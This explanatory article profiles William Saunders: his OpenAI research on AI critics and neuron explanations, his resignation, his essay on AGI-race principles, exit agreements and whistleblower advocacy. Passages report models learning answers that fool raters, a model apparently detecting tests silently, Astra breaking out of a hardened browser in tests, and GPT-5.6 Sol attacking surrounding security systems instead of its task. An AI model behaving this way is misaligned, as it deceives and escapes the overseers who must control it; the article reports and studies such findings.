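# William Saunders: his work at OpenAI, his resignation and his Senate testimony

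## His research at OpenAI: AI critics and explanations of neurons

William Saunders is an artificial intelligence researcher who worked at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, from 2021 until he resigned on 15 February 2024. He is best known for signing the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024, comparing OpenAI to the Titanic in July, and testifying before a subcommittee of the US Senate on 17 September. Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* credits him with helping to write the letter.

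Before joining OpenAI, Saunders earned a master's degree in computer science from the University of Waterloo in Canada, then worked as a software engineer and machine learning researcher at Google and at Ought, a non-profit research lab, according to his METR staff profile, *William Saunders*. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, employed him for a time after he left OpenAI.

OpenAI's stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Saunders quoted the company's definition to the senators in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024): "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." He worked on the alignment team, which researched how to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. In July 2023 OpenAI built a new Superalignment team partly out of this group.

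OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) says the company formed the new team because the usual ways of aligning a model depend on people judging its output, and people will not be able to judge systems much smarter than themselves. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and let it take over much of the work. Along the way, AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems, and automated tools would search models for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in their internal workings. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

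Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, but the Superalignment team existed for only about the last seven months of that time. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after he had left. The two papers for which he is best known as a researcher both came out before it was founded. Press coverage can make his time on the team seem longer than it was. Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* accurately calls him a "former Superalignment team member" and quotes him on "my three years at OpenAI", which could suggest that he spent all three years on the team.

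### Teaching a model to find faults

The first paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), deals with scalable oversight, the problem of how people can judge AI output that is too hard for them to check unaided. Developers train language models partly on human ratings. If the raters do not check carefully, a model can learn to produce answers that look good but are wrong in ways the raters tend to miss. One remedy is to have a second AI system point out possible faults. This helps only if checking a reported fault is easier than finding it, as it often is with a bug in a computer program.

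Saunders had taken a different approach to the problem before he joined OpenAI. In 2020 he co-wrote an article on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The article also covered arguments too complicated for the judge to find the flaw.

For the 2022 paper, the team trained language models on several tasks. In the base task, the model received a passage and a question and wrote a short summary of one aspect of the passage. In the critique task, it also received the summary and had to name a flaw in it. In the refinement task, it rewrote the summary using the critique. In two yes-or-no tasks, it judged whether a summary contained a flaw and whether a critique was valid and helpful. Human labellers wrote the training examples, starting from a dataset of over 6,000 questions and summaries on more than 2,000 passages, mostly short stories, Wikipedia articles and news.

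One example from the paper uses a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. It ends with thanks to "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The question is where the story is set, and the answer gives the setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The refined answer puts the story in "a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft".

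To test whether such critiques help people, the researchers asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws. On summaries the model had written, unassisted labellers found a flaw 54% of the time and assisted labellers 78% of the time.

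Assisted readers might have listed more flaws only because they accepted bad suggestions, so the team tested whether they also caught more known flaws. Some labellers had written summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw, and the researchers asked them whether others had caught it. Unassisted readers caught it 27% of the time and assisted readers 45%, each give or take 5 points. (The paper's introduction gives the increase as 50%, but it is nearer to two-thirds.) The share of critiques that the summary's writer judged valid barely changed, from 73% without help to 71% with it.

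This is decent evidence that the AI critics helped the labellers, though the task was easy. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and the labellers could do the whole job themselves in about ten minutes. Saunders and colleagues called the result a proof of concept and warned that it might not carry over to work that people cannot check.

They also left unsolved the problem that a model may be able to detect that an answer is flawed but fail to put the flaw into words. To measure this, the team had the model write two answers to each question, then chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's score for how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. The second used the model's written critiques, and a person judged how serious each critique was. Choosing at random would score 50%, and choosing perfectly would score 75%.

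Choosing summaries by the flaw score worked better than choosing them by the critiques, and the difference stayed about the same from small models to large ones. The flaw score also did better on a type of logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. The researchers interpreted the gap on summaries as a sign that even large models have relevant knowledge they do not express. They also noted a less interesting possibility, that the flaw score might partly reflect a labeller's writing style, if some labellers tend to write worse summaries. In either case, the human overseer gets a warning without a reason, which is hard to act on.

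### Critics after 2022

OpenAI researchers later trained another critic, based on GPT-4, to find bugs in code, and it beat representative human reviewers on hard examples. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe automated review as a response to AI systems that write code faster than people can inspect it. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that an AI reviewer checks every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. That figure measures how useful developers find the comments, so it doesn't account for bugs that both the reviewer and the developer missed. Trębacz also listed over-reliance among the new risks.

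Over-reliance on AI help has proved a real problem. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts who saw the AI's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than people without help on the cases the AI had got wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two leading answers improved people's accuracy when the model was right but did not meaningfully improve it when the model was wrong. The 2022 labellers may have fared better partly because a critique, unlike a verdict, gives the reader something specific to look up.

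*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps an AI judge. A weaker model judged whether a stronger model's answer to a coding or logic problem was correct. Adding a critic clearly improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Although five pairings is a small sample, a single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate, which is encouraging for the simple set-up of 2022.

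A model can benefit from a weaker model's critiques if it is capable enough to use them. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of a set of competition mathematics problems on the first try wrote critiques for a model that solved about 72%, and the stronger model's score rose to 75%.

### Explaining neurons, and grading the explanations

Saunders's second line of work was interpretability, research on what happens inside a neural network and why it gives the output it does. A network such as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, contains many thousands of small units called neurons. A neuron produces a number, called its activation, for each word or piece of a word in a text. Researchers used to work out what a neuron responds to by reading the passages where its activation is high, which isn't feasible for a network with billions of parameters.

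*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain neurons. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the method in three steps. First, GPT-4 receives passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activations marked, and writes a short explanation such as "words for animals". Second, in a step called simulation, GPT-4 receives only that explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each word. Third, a program scores the explanation by computing the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

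Take an invented neuron and a five-word sentence:

| | The | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted from "words for animals" | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Predicted from "words for dogs" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With *a* for the real activations, *p* for the predicted ones and a bar for the average of each row, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum (a-\bar a)(p-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum (a-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (p-\bar p)^2}}$$

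Each of the three rows averages 2. For "words for animals", the top of the fraction is 30 and the bottom is √48 × √30, or about 37.9, so the score is 0.79. "Words for dogs" scores 0.97. A perfect match scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the real activations score about 0. Doubling every prediction would leave the score the same, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

According to the contribution statement in Bills and colleagues' paper, Nick Cammarata had the idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons. Saunders "came up with the initial simulation and scoring methodology and implementation", and he led and managed the project with Jeff Wu. His clearest individual contribution was therefore the test of whether an explanation is any good.

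OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and just over 1,000 of them, about a third of one percent, scored 0.8 or more on that test. The company acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. The method also did worse on larger models, which matter most for safety.

OpenAI also listed deeper limits. One neuron may respond to several unrelated things, or to something people have no word for. An explanation describes which text activates a neuron but not how the neuron affects the rest of the network. Because scores measure correlation, an explanation with a high score may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

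Saunders next worked on explaining what neurons do. OpenAI promoted him to manage a team of four that studied the parts of a model in context, and this work led to the Transformer Debugger, a free tool for tracing why a small language model behaves as it does. A typical question for the tool is why the model produced one word rather than another (Mossing, Bills and colleagues, *Transformer Debugger*, 2024). The tool finds the components that contributed to the choice, shows an automatically generated explanation of what activates each, and traces the connections between them. Users can also alter a component while the model runs and see the effect. *Transformer Debugger* is dated 12 March 2024, almost four weeks after Saunders left, and lists him among its eleven contributors.

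He continued to work on the subject for a while. His publications page at the research group FAR.AI, *William Saunders*, lists a July 2024 paper on circuits, the groups of model components that researchers think produce a particular behaviour. The paper reports that scores for how faithfully a circuit accounts for the behaviour depend partly on the researchers' choices of method.

### Where automated explanation stands

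Others soon made the explain-and-score method cheaper. Researchers also now mostly explain "features" instead of single neurons. Features are patterns of activity that a second network extracts, and they more often correspond to one concept. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million features would cost about $1,300 with its pipeline, against roughly $200,000 with earlier methods. It also pointed out that simulation scoring rates broad explanations too highly. If a feature responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word stop" can still score well. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2025) added five cheaper scoring methods.

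Chen (2026) later challenged the scoring itself in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, using a sample of 400 neurons from OpenAI's released data. For each neuron, the files list the passages with the highest activations first. Chen tried a rule that ignores the explanation and predicts activity throughout the first five passages. It scored 0.227, while GPT-4's published simulations, which used the explanations, scored 0.160.

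Chen picked the rule after seeing the data, which makes it look better than it is. Even so, the result means that a score from that dataset is weak evidence about an explanation unless it is higher than such a shortcut can achieve. Simulation can still work. On text Chen prepared to remove a similar shortcut, a different simulator scored 0.331 with the real explanations of 49 features and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

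Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, object to the whole process because language models both write and grade the explanations, and there are no known correct explanations to compare them with. They want people back in the process, and built a tool that directs human reviewers to the features most worth examining.

A recent method from Anthropic, a rival AI company, builds a similar test into the training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to turn a pattern of activity into text and another to rebuild the activity from that text alone. A closer reconstruction indicates a better explanation. Dan Mossing and Jeff Wu co-wrote both this paper and the 2023 one. Anthropic used the method to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where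 the model appeared to detect that it was being tested, though its output didn't mention this. The explanations also contain invented details, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other means.

Saunders later told senators that nobody knew how to make much more capable systems safe. He had worked on that problem himself, and he and his colleagues had acknowledged that their results were partial. His papers don't address how OpenAI's leaders weighed safety against a launch date. The evidence on that starts with his own account of why he left.

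## His own account of why he resigned

Saunders has explained his resignation several times, usually at greater length than before. In May 2024 he posted a short notice on a forum, under the name William_S, that listed his jobs at OpenAI and the date he resigned but gave no reason. When a reader asked why he had posted it, he answered "No comment." Another reader guessed that he had signed a confidentiality agreement that also forbade him to mention the agreement itself. Saunders later confirmed that OpenAI had given him a non-disparagement agreement when he left.

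In June Saunders gave an interview to the Center for Humane Technology's podcast. According to the podcast's summary, he quit over "systemic issues". In July he compared OpenAI to the Titanic, and in August he published an essay that is still his fullest explanation. He gave his shortest explanation in September, when he told the Senate that he had "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI."

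### The Titanic and the Apollo programme

In the 3 July 2024 episode of Alex Kantrowitz's podcast, Saunders said he had sometimes asked himself at OpenAI whether the company was more like the Apollo space programme or the Titanic. "I really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI," he said, as Tangermann reports.

He admired the Apollo programme's ability to survive a failure. When an accident crippled Apollo 13 on its way to the Moon, the programme had enough redundancy, and adapted well enough, to bring the crew home. The Titanic, which people called unsinkable, did not have enough lifeboats for everyone aboard. Inquirer Tech's *Former OpenAI employee* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's "priorities are more like a product company", and reports his view that the company relied too heavily on its existing safety measures. The lifeboats stood for preparations that would protect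 people if those measures failed.

The Titanic comparison works best on timing, since a ship has to carry its lifeboats before it sails. It also works on the law, because the Titanic's 20 lifeboats exceeded the 16 that British rules required but could hold only about half the people aboard. Saunders wrote in August that he knew of no law that would stop a company from releasing an AI system it considered a danger to humanity.

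Apollo is a weaker model, partly because three astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967. When Business Insider brought up the programme's safety failings, Saunders replied that nobody can develop a new technology "with zero risk" and that he wanted OpenAI to take "all possible reasonable steps". Apollo was also a race against the Soviet Union, and his August essay is largely a warning about races. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to improvise repairs, whereas nobody understands large AI models that well, as Saunders's own work on neurons had shown.

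### The argument over Critical-risk systems

In his August essay, *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders says he first saw warning signs in how OpenAI's leaders made decisions about the models they already had. He proposed ideas to people in power and felt ignored.

In late 2023 OpenAI was discussing a draft of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for rating dangerous capabilities. The draft covered cyberattacks, persuasion, uncontrolled autonomous systems, and help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A model would get the top rating, Critical, if it could, for example, create a new biological threat capable of killing millions, or do AI research entirely by itself and so set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement.

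Saunders thought much of the framework was useful, but he was disturbed that the first draft did not rule out releasing a system that OpenAI knew to be Critical. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether one couldn't imagine wanting to deploy such a system. Saunders took the executive to be asking whether OpenAI should put the world at risk if it thought that was the right thing to do. He and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release High or Critical systems unless the company could reduce the risk. OpenAI made the commitment, and he gives it some credit for that.

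He remained uncomfortable with who would apply the rule. The CEO was the main judge of whether a system had become safe enough to deploy. A Safety Advisory Group would advise the company's leadership, which could override it, and the plan did not make clear whether anyone outside the company would have a say. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the CEO, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Saunders writes that he lost trust in the old board's ability to govern and in the good faith of the company's leaders. He resigned 90 days after the firing.

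He had meant to leave quietly, but he writes that the non-disparagement agreement "broke my trust completely". He received it when he left, so it helps explain why he became a public critic but not why he resigned.

Saunders is the best source on his own reasons, and some details make his account more believable. He credits OpenAI where he thinks it acted well, and he later added a note to the essay admitting that he had overlooked one attempt at an alternative to racing. The sequence of events also fits his account. But he wrote the essay six months after resigning. By then the dispute over the exit agreement had convinced him that his fears were right, which may have affected his memory of earlier meetings. He does not name the executive and gives the question only from memory. The question could also have been an ordinary way of testing a rule before adopting it.

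Saunders's account has limited support from others. The writer and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Scoop* (2024), interviewed three people who had left OpenAI after the board crisis. He found that their accounts agreed that the company had broken promises and that they had lost faith in Altman and in the company's commitment to safety. Only Saunders spoke on the record. He told Marcus that he was concerned about how a company would release a dangerous product in future, not about any particular product OpenAI was about to launch. Marcus writes that Saunders left because he no longer believed OpenAI would honour its safety commitments. The essay supports a narrower claim, because it identifies no specific safety commitment that OpenAI had broken by February 2024.

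OpenAI's public response to its safety critics has mostly been about its structure. When it dissolved the Superalignment team, it announced a new safety and security committee, as Tangermann notes. Altman was a member at first, but in September 2024 OpenAI turned it into a board committee without him and gave it the power to delay releases. That partly addresses the complaint about the CEO's power, but not the question of what the executive meant.

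### Rules for people who might be wrong

The rest of the essay is about how anyone in such a position should act. Saunders imagines himself as a nuclear physicist in the 1940s. He might have joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to stop Hitler from threatening the world with one. He might then have watched the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki knowing that he had helped. He likes to think he would have resigned once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did.

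A person who always picks the action that seems to have the best consequences has little protection against false information or biased thinking. People could make plausible arguments from consequences for joining the project, and for dropping the bombs. Saunders prefers rules that would be good for anyone in a similar situation to follow, including people who turn out to be wrong. Philosophers call this rule consequentialism, as opposed to act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own results. One reader replied that his principles also follow from act consequentialism, provided the person applying it is humble enough about their own judgement.

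The first two principles cover decisions that carry some risk of disaster. Principle 1 is to seek the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow. At a minimum, people with no conflict of interest should take part, and ideally the public and other countries should too. Saunders doubts that even the people who worked to make a system safe can judge its dangers clearly, because they have put so much into it.

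Principle 2 is not to impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Independent reviewers should check the case, and the benefits should exceed the costs by a wide margin. A ratio of 1.1 to 1 would not be enough, he writes, but 10 to 1 might be, if the people calculating are confident that they haven't made a tenfold error. He ranks the evidence that a system is safe from best to worst:

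1. A mathematical proof that the risk is impossible, which he thinks nobody can produce for AI.
2. A theory solid enough to estimate the risk precisely, which is possible in nuclear physics but probably not in AI.
3. A "safety case", meaning an argument that dangerous behaviour can't happen, which scientists broadly accept and tests support.
4. Extensive tests that try to bring out dangerous capabilities and fail.
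5. Tests that do find a danger, followed by a fix deep enough to prevent all similar problems.
6. Tests that find a danger, followed by a patch for that one behaviour.
7. An argument for safety in which independent reviewers find serious flaws.
8. An argument for safety that no independent reviewer has examined.
9. "Vibes", where people have used the system a little and guess that it is fine.

Saunders calls the sixth level "unacceptably perilous" when the risk is catastrophic, because developers who don't understand a problem can't tell how many similar problems remain.

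Saunders gave the first nuclear test as an example of a risk he could have accepted. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but Saunders wrote that calculations had ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt. He added that even a one in a thousand chance would probably have been too high. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the calculations were good, but that Enrico Fermi and others kept rechecking them up to the day of the test. If the reader is right, the test may not have met Saunders's standard.

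Principles 3 to 6 are about races, and his definition of a race is unusual. Suppose an action would be bad for everyone else, but Alice takes it because it improves her chance of beating Bob and she believes the world will be better off if she wins. By this definition she is racing, even if nothing she does makes Bob go any faster. It follows that an employee of a Western AI company who thinks the world would be safer with slower progress towards AGI should regard the company as being in a race.

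Saunders argues that anyone in a race should write down in advance the conditions for stopping and have a plan for doing so. For an AI company, stopping would mean moving staff from building more capable models to making existing ones more reliable, since closing the company would not be realistic. He says racers should also check how close their rivals really are, compare the harm of losing with the harm of racing, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. On China, he admits that he fears an authoritarian state developing dangerous technology, but he is more afraid of both sides cutting corners on safety.

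Principle 7 is not to give power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account. The physicist Leo Szilárd helped persuade President Roosevelt to take the atomic bomb seriously, and later petitioned President Truman to offer Japan surrender terms before using it, but the petition never reached Truman. Principle 8 is to notice when you can no longer uphold your own principles, for example because leaders withhold information from you or leave bad decisions uncorrected. Saunders writes that the safest default is then to leave. Principle 8 closely matches his own last months at OpenAI, so the principles can't count as independent support for his decision. He says he began thinking about them during the framework debate, but he was still revising them in August 2024, when the draft that Marcus described had nine.

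### Objections and concessions

Readers on the forum LessWrong challenged both principles about high-risk decisions. In the comments on *Principles for the AGI Race*, one reader argued that a tenfold margin would cripple even responsible developers. For example, an American government project might have an 8% chance of leading to an AI takeover and a rival Chinese project a 50% chance, with independent experts considering both estimates reasonable. A tenfold rule would stop the American project even though the Chinese one was about six times as dangerous. The reader was not confident that ten was too high, and acknowledged that a rule could be right even if it crippled developers.

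Saunders wrote that he no longer endorsed a tenfold margin when applied to the probability of catastrophe. He suggested instead requiring something like a 95% chance that the action does more good than harm, after allowing for one's own bias, and said people should still be suspicious when costs and benefits are almost equal. This version handles the example better, but it depends just as heavily on who does the estimating. Another reader proposed examining that directly, by asking how many people without a conflict of interest had thought carefully about the decision and how far they agreed.

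A user called Raemon objected to "broad authority", wanting the principle to be true but doubting it because a decision that has to satisfy a very broad group often ends up confused or settles on the lowest common denominator. Raemon quoted an earlier essay on choosing whom to be accountable to, and the discussion turned to the worry that organisations answerable to the general public learn to do public relations instead of telling the truth. Saunders conceded that the principle was "pretty under-defined" and that he may have been too idealistic. He kept a weaker version, in which the test is whether decision-makers are trying at all to answer to a wider group of people.

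He also softened the advice to leave. He wrote that whether to act on a principle depends on practical matters, such as how much power a person has and whether a better job is available. He would not blame someone who thought it through and concluded that there was no real way to change anything.

In the essay, Saunders said his next job would be in "building government or civil society capacity" and encouraged other researchers to consider the same. His time at METR, an independent tester, fits that plan. METR now lists him as former technical staff.

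### What happened to the commitment

OpenAI included the commitment in the Preparedness Framework it published in December 2023. Under that version, OpenAI scored each model before and after safety measures, and could release it only if the second score was Medium or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category, along with the second score. Ratings now describe a model's capabilities, and OpenAI can release even a Critical model if it believes the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, explains that the revision also requires safeguards for Critical models during development.

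So OpenAI has kept a looser version of the commitment Saunders argued for. It no longer has to reduce the remaining risk to a named level, only to one it finds acceptable. The CEO, or someone the CEO chooses, still makes the final decision, with a board committee overseeing it.

The rule's first real test came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for a coming model, Astra. A model is rated Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can without human help find and exploit flaws in many well-defended systems that the software's makers don't know about. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

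OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. In tests run by experts, Astra had broken out of a hardened web browser and run commands on the computer running it. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. It released the model two days after confirming the rating (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). In November it introduced a specialised model for finding and fixing security flaws (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, 2026).

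OpenAI didn't break its own rule by releasing Astra, because the rule had always allowed release if the company reduced the risk. The headline of *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) says that OpenAI released the model "anyway", which could suggest otherwise. OpenAI also slowed down when it found a danger, which was one thing Saunders had wanted.

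It is less clear whether the evidence would have satisfied him. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one request in twelve for other safeguards to catch. OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but they could belong to the fifth or sixth level on Saunders's scale, because a better score doesn't show whether the developers fixed the cause or only the behaviour they tested for. Saunders accepted that a company might have to weigh such risks against benefits, including help with defence. OpenAI argues that models like Astra let defenders find flaws before attackers do.

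Outsiders had a larger part in testing than Saunders described in 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an independent testing group. But OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough, and Saunders had resigned because he did not trust the company to make that kind of decision alone.

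## The exit agreement, the open letters and protection for whistleblowers

Before May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a general release, a contract giving up legal claims against the company. It included a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, which signatories had to keep secret. "Even acknowledging that the NDA [non-disclosure agreement] exists is a violation of it," wrote Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who had seen the agreement, in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduces. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

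Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance team and resigned in April 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Saunders signed to keep the right to sell his equity, according to TIME. In Business Insider's *He quit OpenAI, branding it reckless* (2024), he says that OpenAI gave him seven days to sign and discouraged him from speaking to a lawyer first. The secrecy clause may explain his "No comment" on the forum that May.

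### OpenAI withdraws the agreement

Vox published Piper's report on 17 May 2024. In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not take it from people who refused to sign. He also apologised for the contracts, and wrote that he "did not know this was happening and I should have." Days later Vox obtained leaked documents which, as Gizmodo reported, showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers putting former employees' equity at risk. His signature makes his explanation harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clause.

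In a court declaration, the researcher Todor Markov, a former colleague, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). Markov had moved to Anthropic but still held much of his savings in OpenAI equity. OpenAI did not comment directly on the accusation.

OpenAI told former employees in writing in late May that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

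This did not fully reassure Saunders. OpenAI was a private company, so former employees relied largely on company-organised sales to turn their equity into cash. He told Business Insider that OpenAI had not made clear whether it could keep its critics out of those sales. Later in June, OpenAI said that current and former employees could take part on equal terms.

Saunders had wanted a quiet exit for the sake of colleagues who were staying. In his August essay he objected to the secrecy as well as the threat to equity. He wrote that OpenAI had hidden the agreements from current employees, refused to negotiate, and played the story down when it started to come out. He also thought the agreements could undermine OpenAI's safety rules. If a member of the Safety Advisory Group opposed a release, the company could fire that person and then use the equity to keep them quiet, so neither the public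 nor the government would hear of the dispute. He gave no example of this happening.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. According to a letter to Altman from Senator Warren's office (2024), they alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made employees waive rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers. If the allegations were true, the agreements were unlawful as well as harsh.

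### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Saunders told Business Insider that its principles grew out of the exit agreements and the firing of a colleague who had raised concerns about safety and security.

That colleague appears to be Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team who had sent the board a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient". He says that the company told staff it fired him for sharing a document of safety ideas with outside researchers, but that his dealings with the board were also a reason.

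The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles, which Saunders later attached to his Senate testimony:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will help set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
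3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which people can take concerns to any of those bodies or to the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle is the most contentious. Employees should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one exists, and go public only if that fails. They remain free to go straight to the public if there is no such channel. In both cases, they should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. This gives companies that want to protect their secrets a good reason to create a channel.

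The principle does not specify who decides whether a channel is adequate or has failed. In practice, the worried employee would often decide. This is in some tension with Saunders's later essay, which warns that people can misjudge risks and calls for independent review of dangerous decisions.

### The case for it, and the objections

The signatories' main argument was that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Bullock and Arnold (2025) give a hypothetical example in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. A company's own tests show that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results.

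A prosecutor might conclude after a disaster that this was a crime, but before one it is unclear whether the company has broken any law. California's general whistleblower statute, which Bullock and Arnold consider the most important existing protection for people at leading AI companies, covers only violations of law. An employee who reported this to a government agency in confidence might therefore have no remedy if the company then fired them.

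Wider protection has precedents. US federal employees can report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law, and railway workers can report hazardous conditions.

Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that safety work depends on confidentiality. He wrote that colleagues will share sensitive information with a safety team only if they trust the team to keep it private, and he called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation", TIME reports. This is a serious drawback, because safety researchers will find fewer problems if engineers start leaving them out of meetings. But a confidential process protects the public only if the company's leaders act on what they learn, and the signatories doubted that they would.

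Bullock and Arnold support whistleblower protection but warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees hand valuable technical secrets to competitors. The signatories had partly anticipated this by excluding trade secrets from open criticism. But the evidence that a model is dangerous may be confidential, and in their last principle they accept that some of it may have to be made public.

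A commentator writing for CASMI, an AI safety centre at Northwestern University, thought the letter focused too much on legal protection and too little on the dangers, and would have been more impressed if the signatories had simply spoken out. Saunders was doing so, at some financial risk, though people still working at the companies also risked losing their jobs.

OpenAI told reporters that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reports that the company also pointed to regular question-and-answer sessions with the board and to leadership office hours. Neither is anonymous or involves anyone outside the company. Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

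### What he told the Senate

Saunders made the argument to a Senate subcommittee in September. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) records him saying under oath that OpenAI gave the agreement to every departing employee, and that anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity. This matches the Vox report.

Saunders asked for a government contact who would understand a technical concern and have some power to act on it, because employees could not tell which part of the government had the right expertise. He also asked for legal protection for whistleblowers who report a suspected "harm or risk imposed on society" as well as those who report a suspected violation of law.

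Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, agreed that employees don't know when or how to blow the whistle. She had to teach herself the difference between whistleblowing and breaking a confidentiality agreement. She wanted an agency that people could call with hypothetical questions, and suggested that companies explain whistleblowing when new staff join. She said a whistleblower faced a rich company's lawyers alone and might lose the salary needed to pay for a lawyer.

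Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that because there are few rules on AI, an employee has to guess whether a worry is enough of a financial matter for the SEC's protections to apply. She concluded that the need for whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules." Three witnesses with different experience of the industry described the same gap, though only Saunders spoke about OpenAI's agreement as someone who had received it.

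### The fight over SB 1047

By then Saunders had backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have filled part of the gap. It would have regulated developers of the most powerful AI models. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should make such rules.

In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told California's governor and legislative leaders on 22 August that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by OpenAI's lobbying. They supported the bill, which would have made developers publish a safety plan and protected employees who told the state's attorney general about an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It protected disclosures to government officials only, which Saunders and Kokotajlo praised as a way of guarding trade secrets. The bill was considerably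 more modest than "Right to Warn", which both had signed less than three months earlier.

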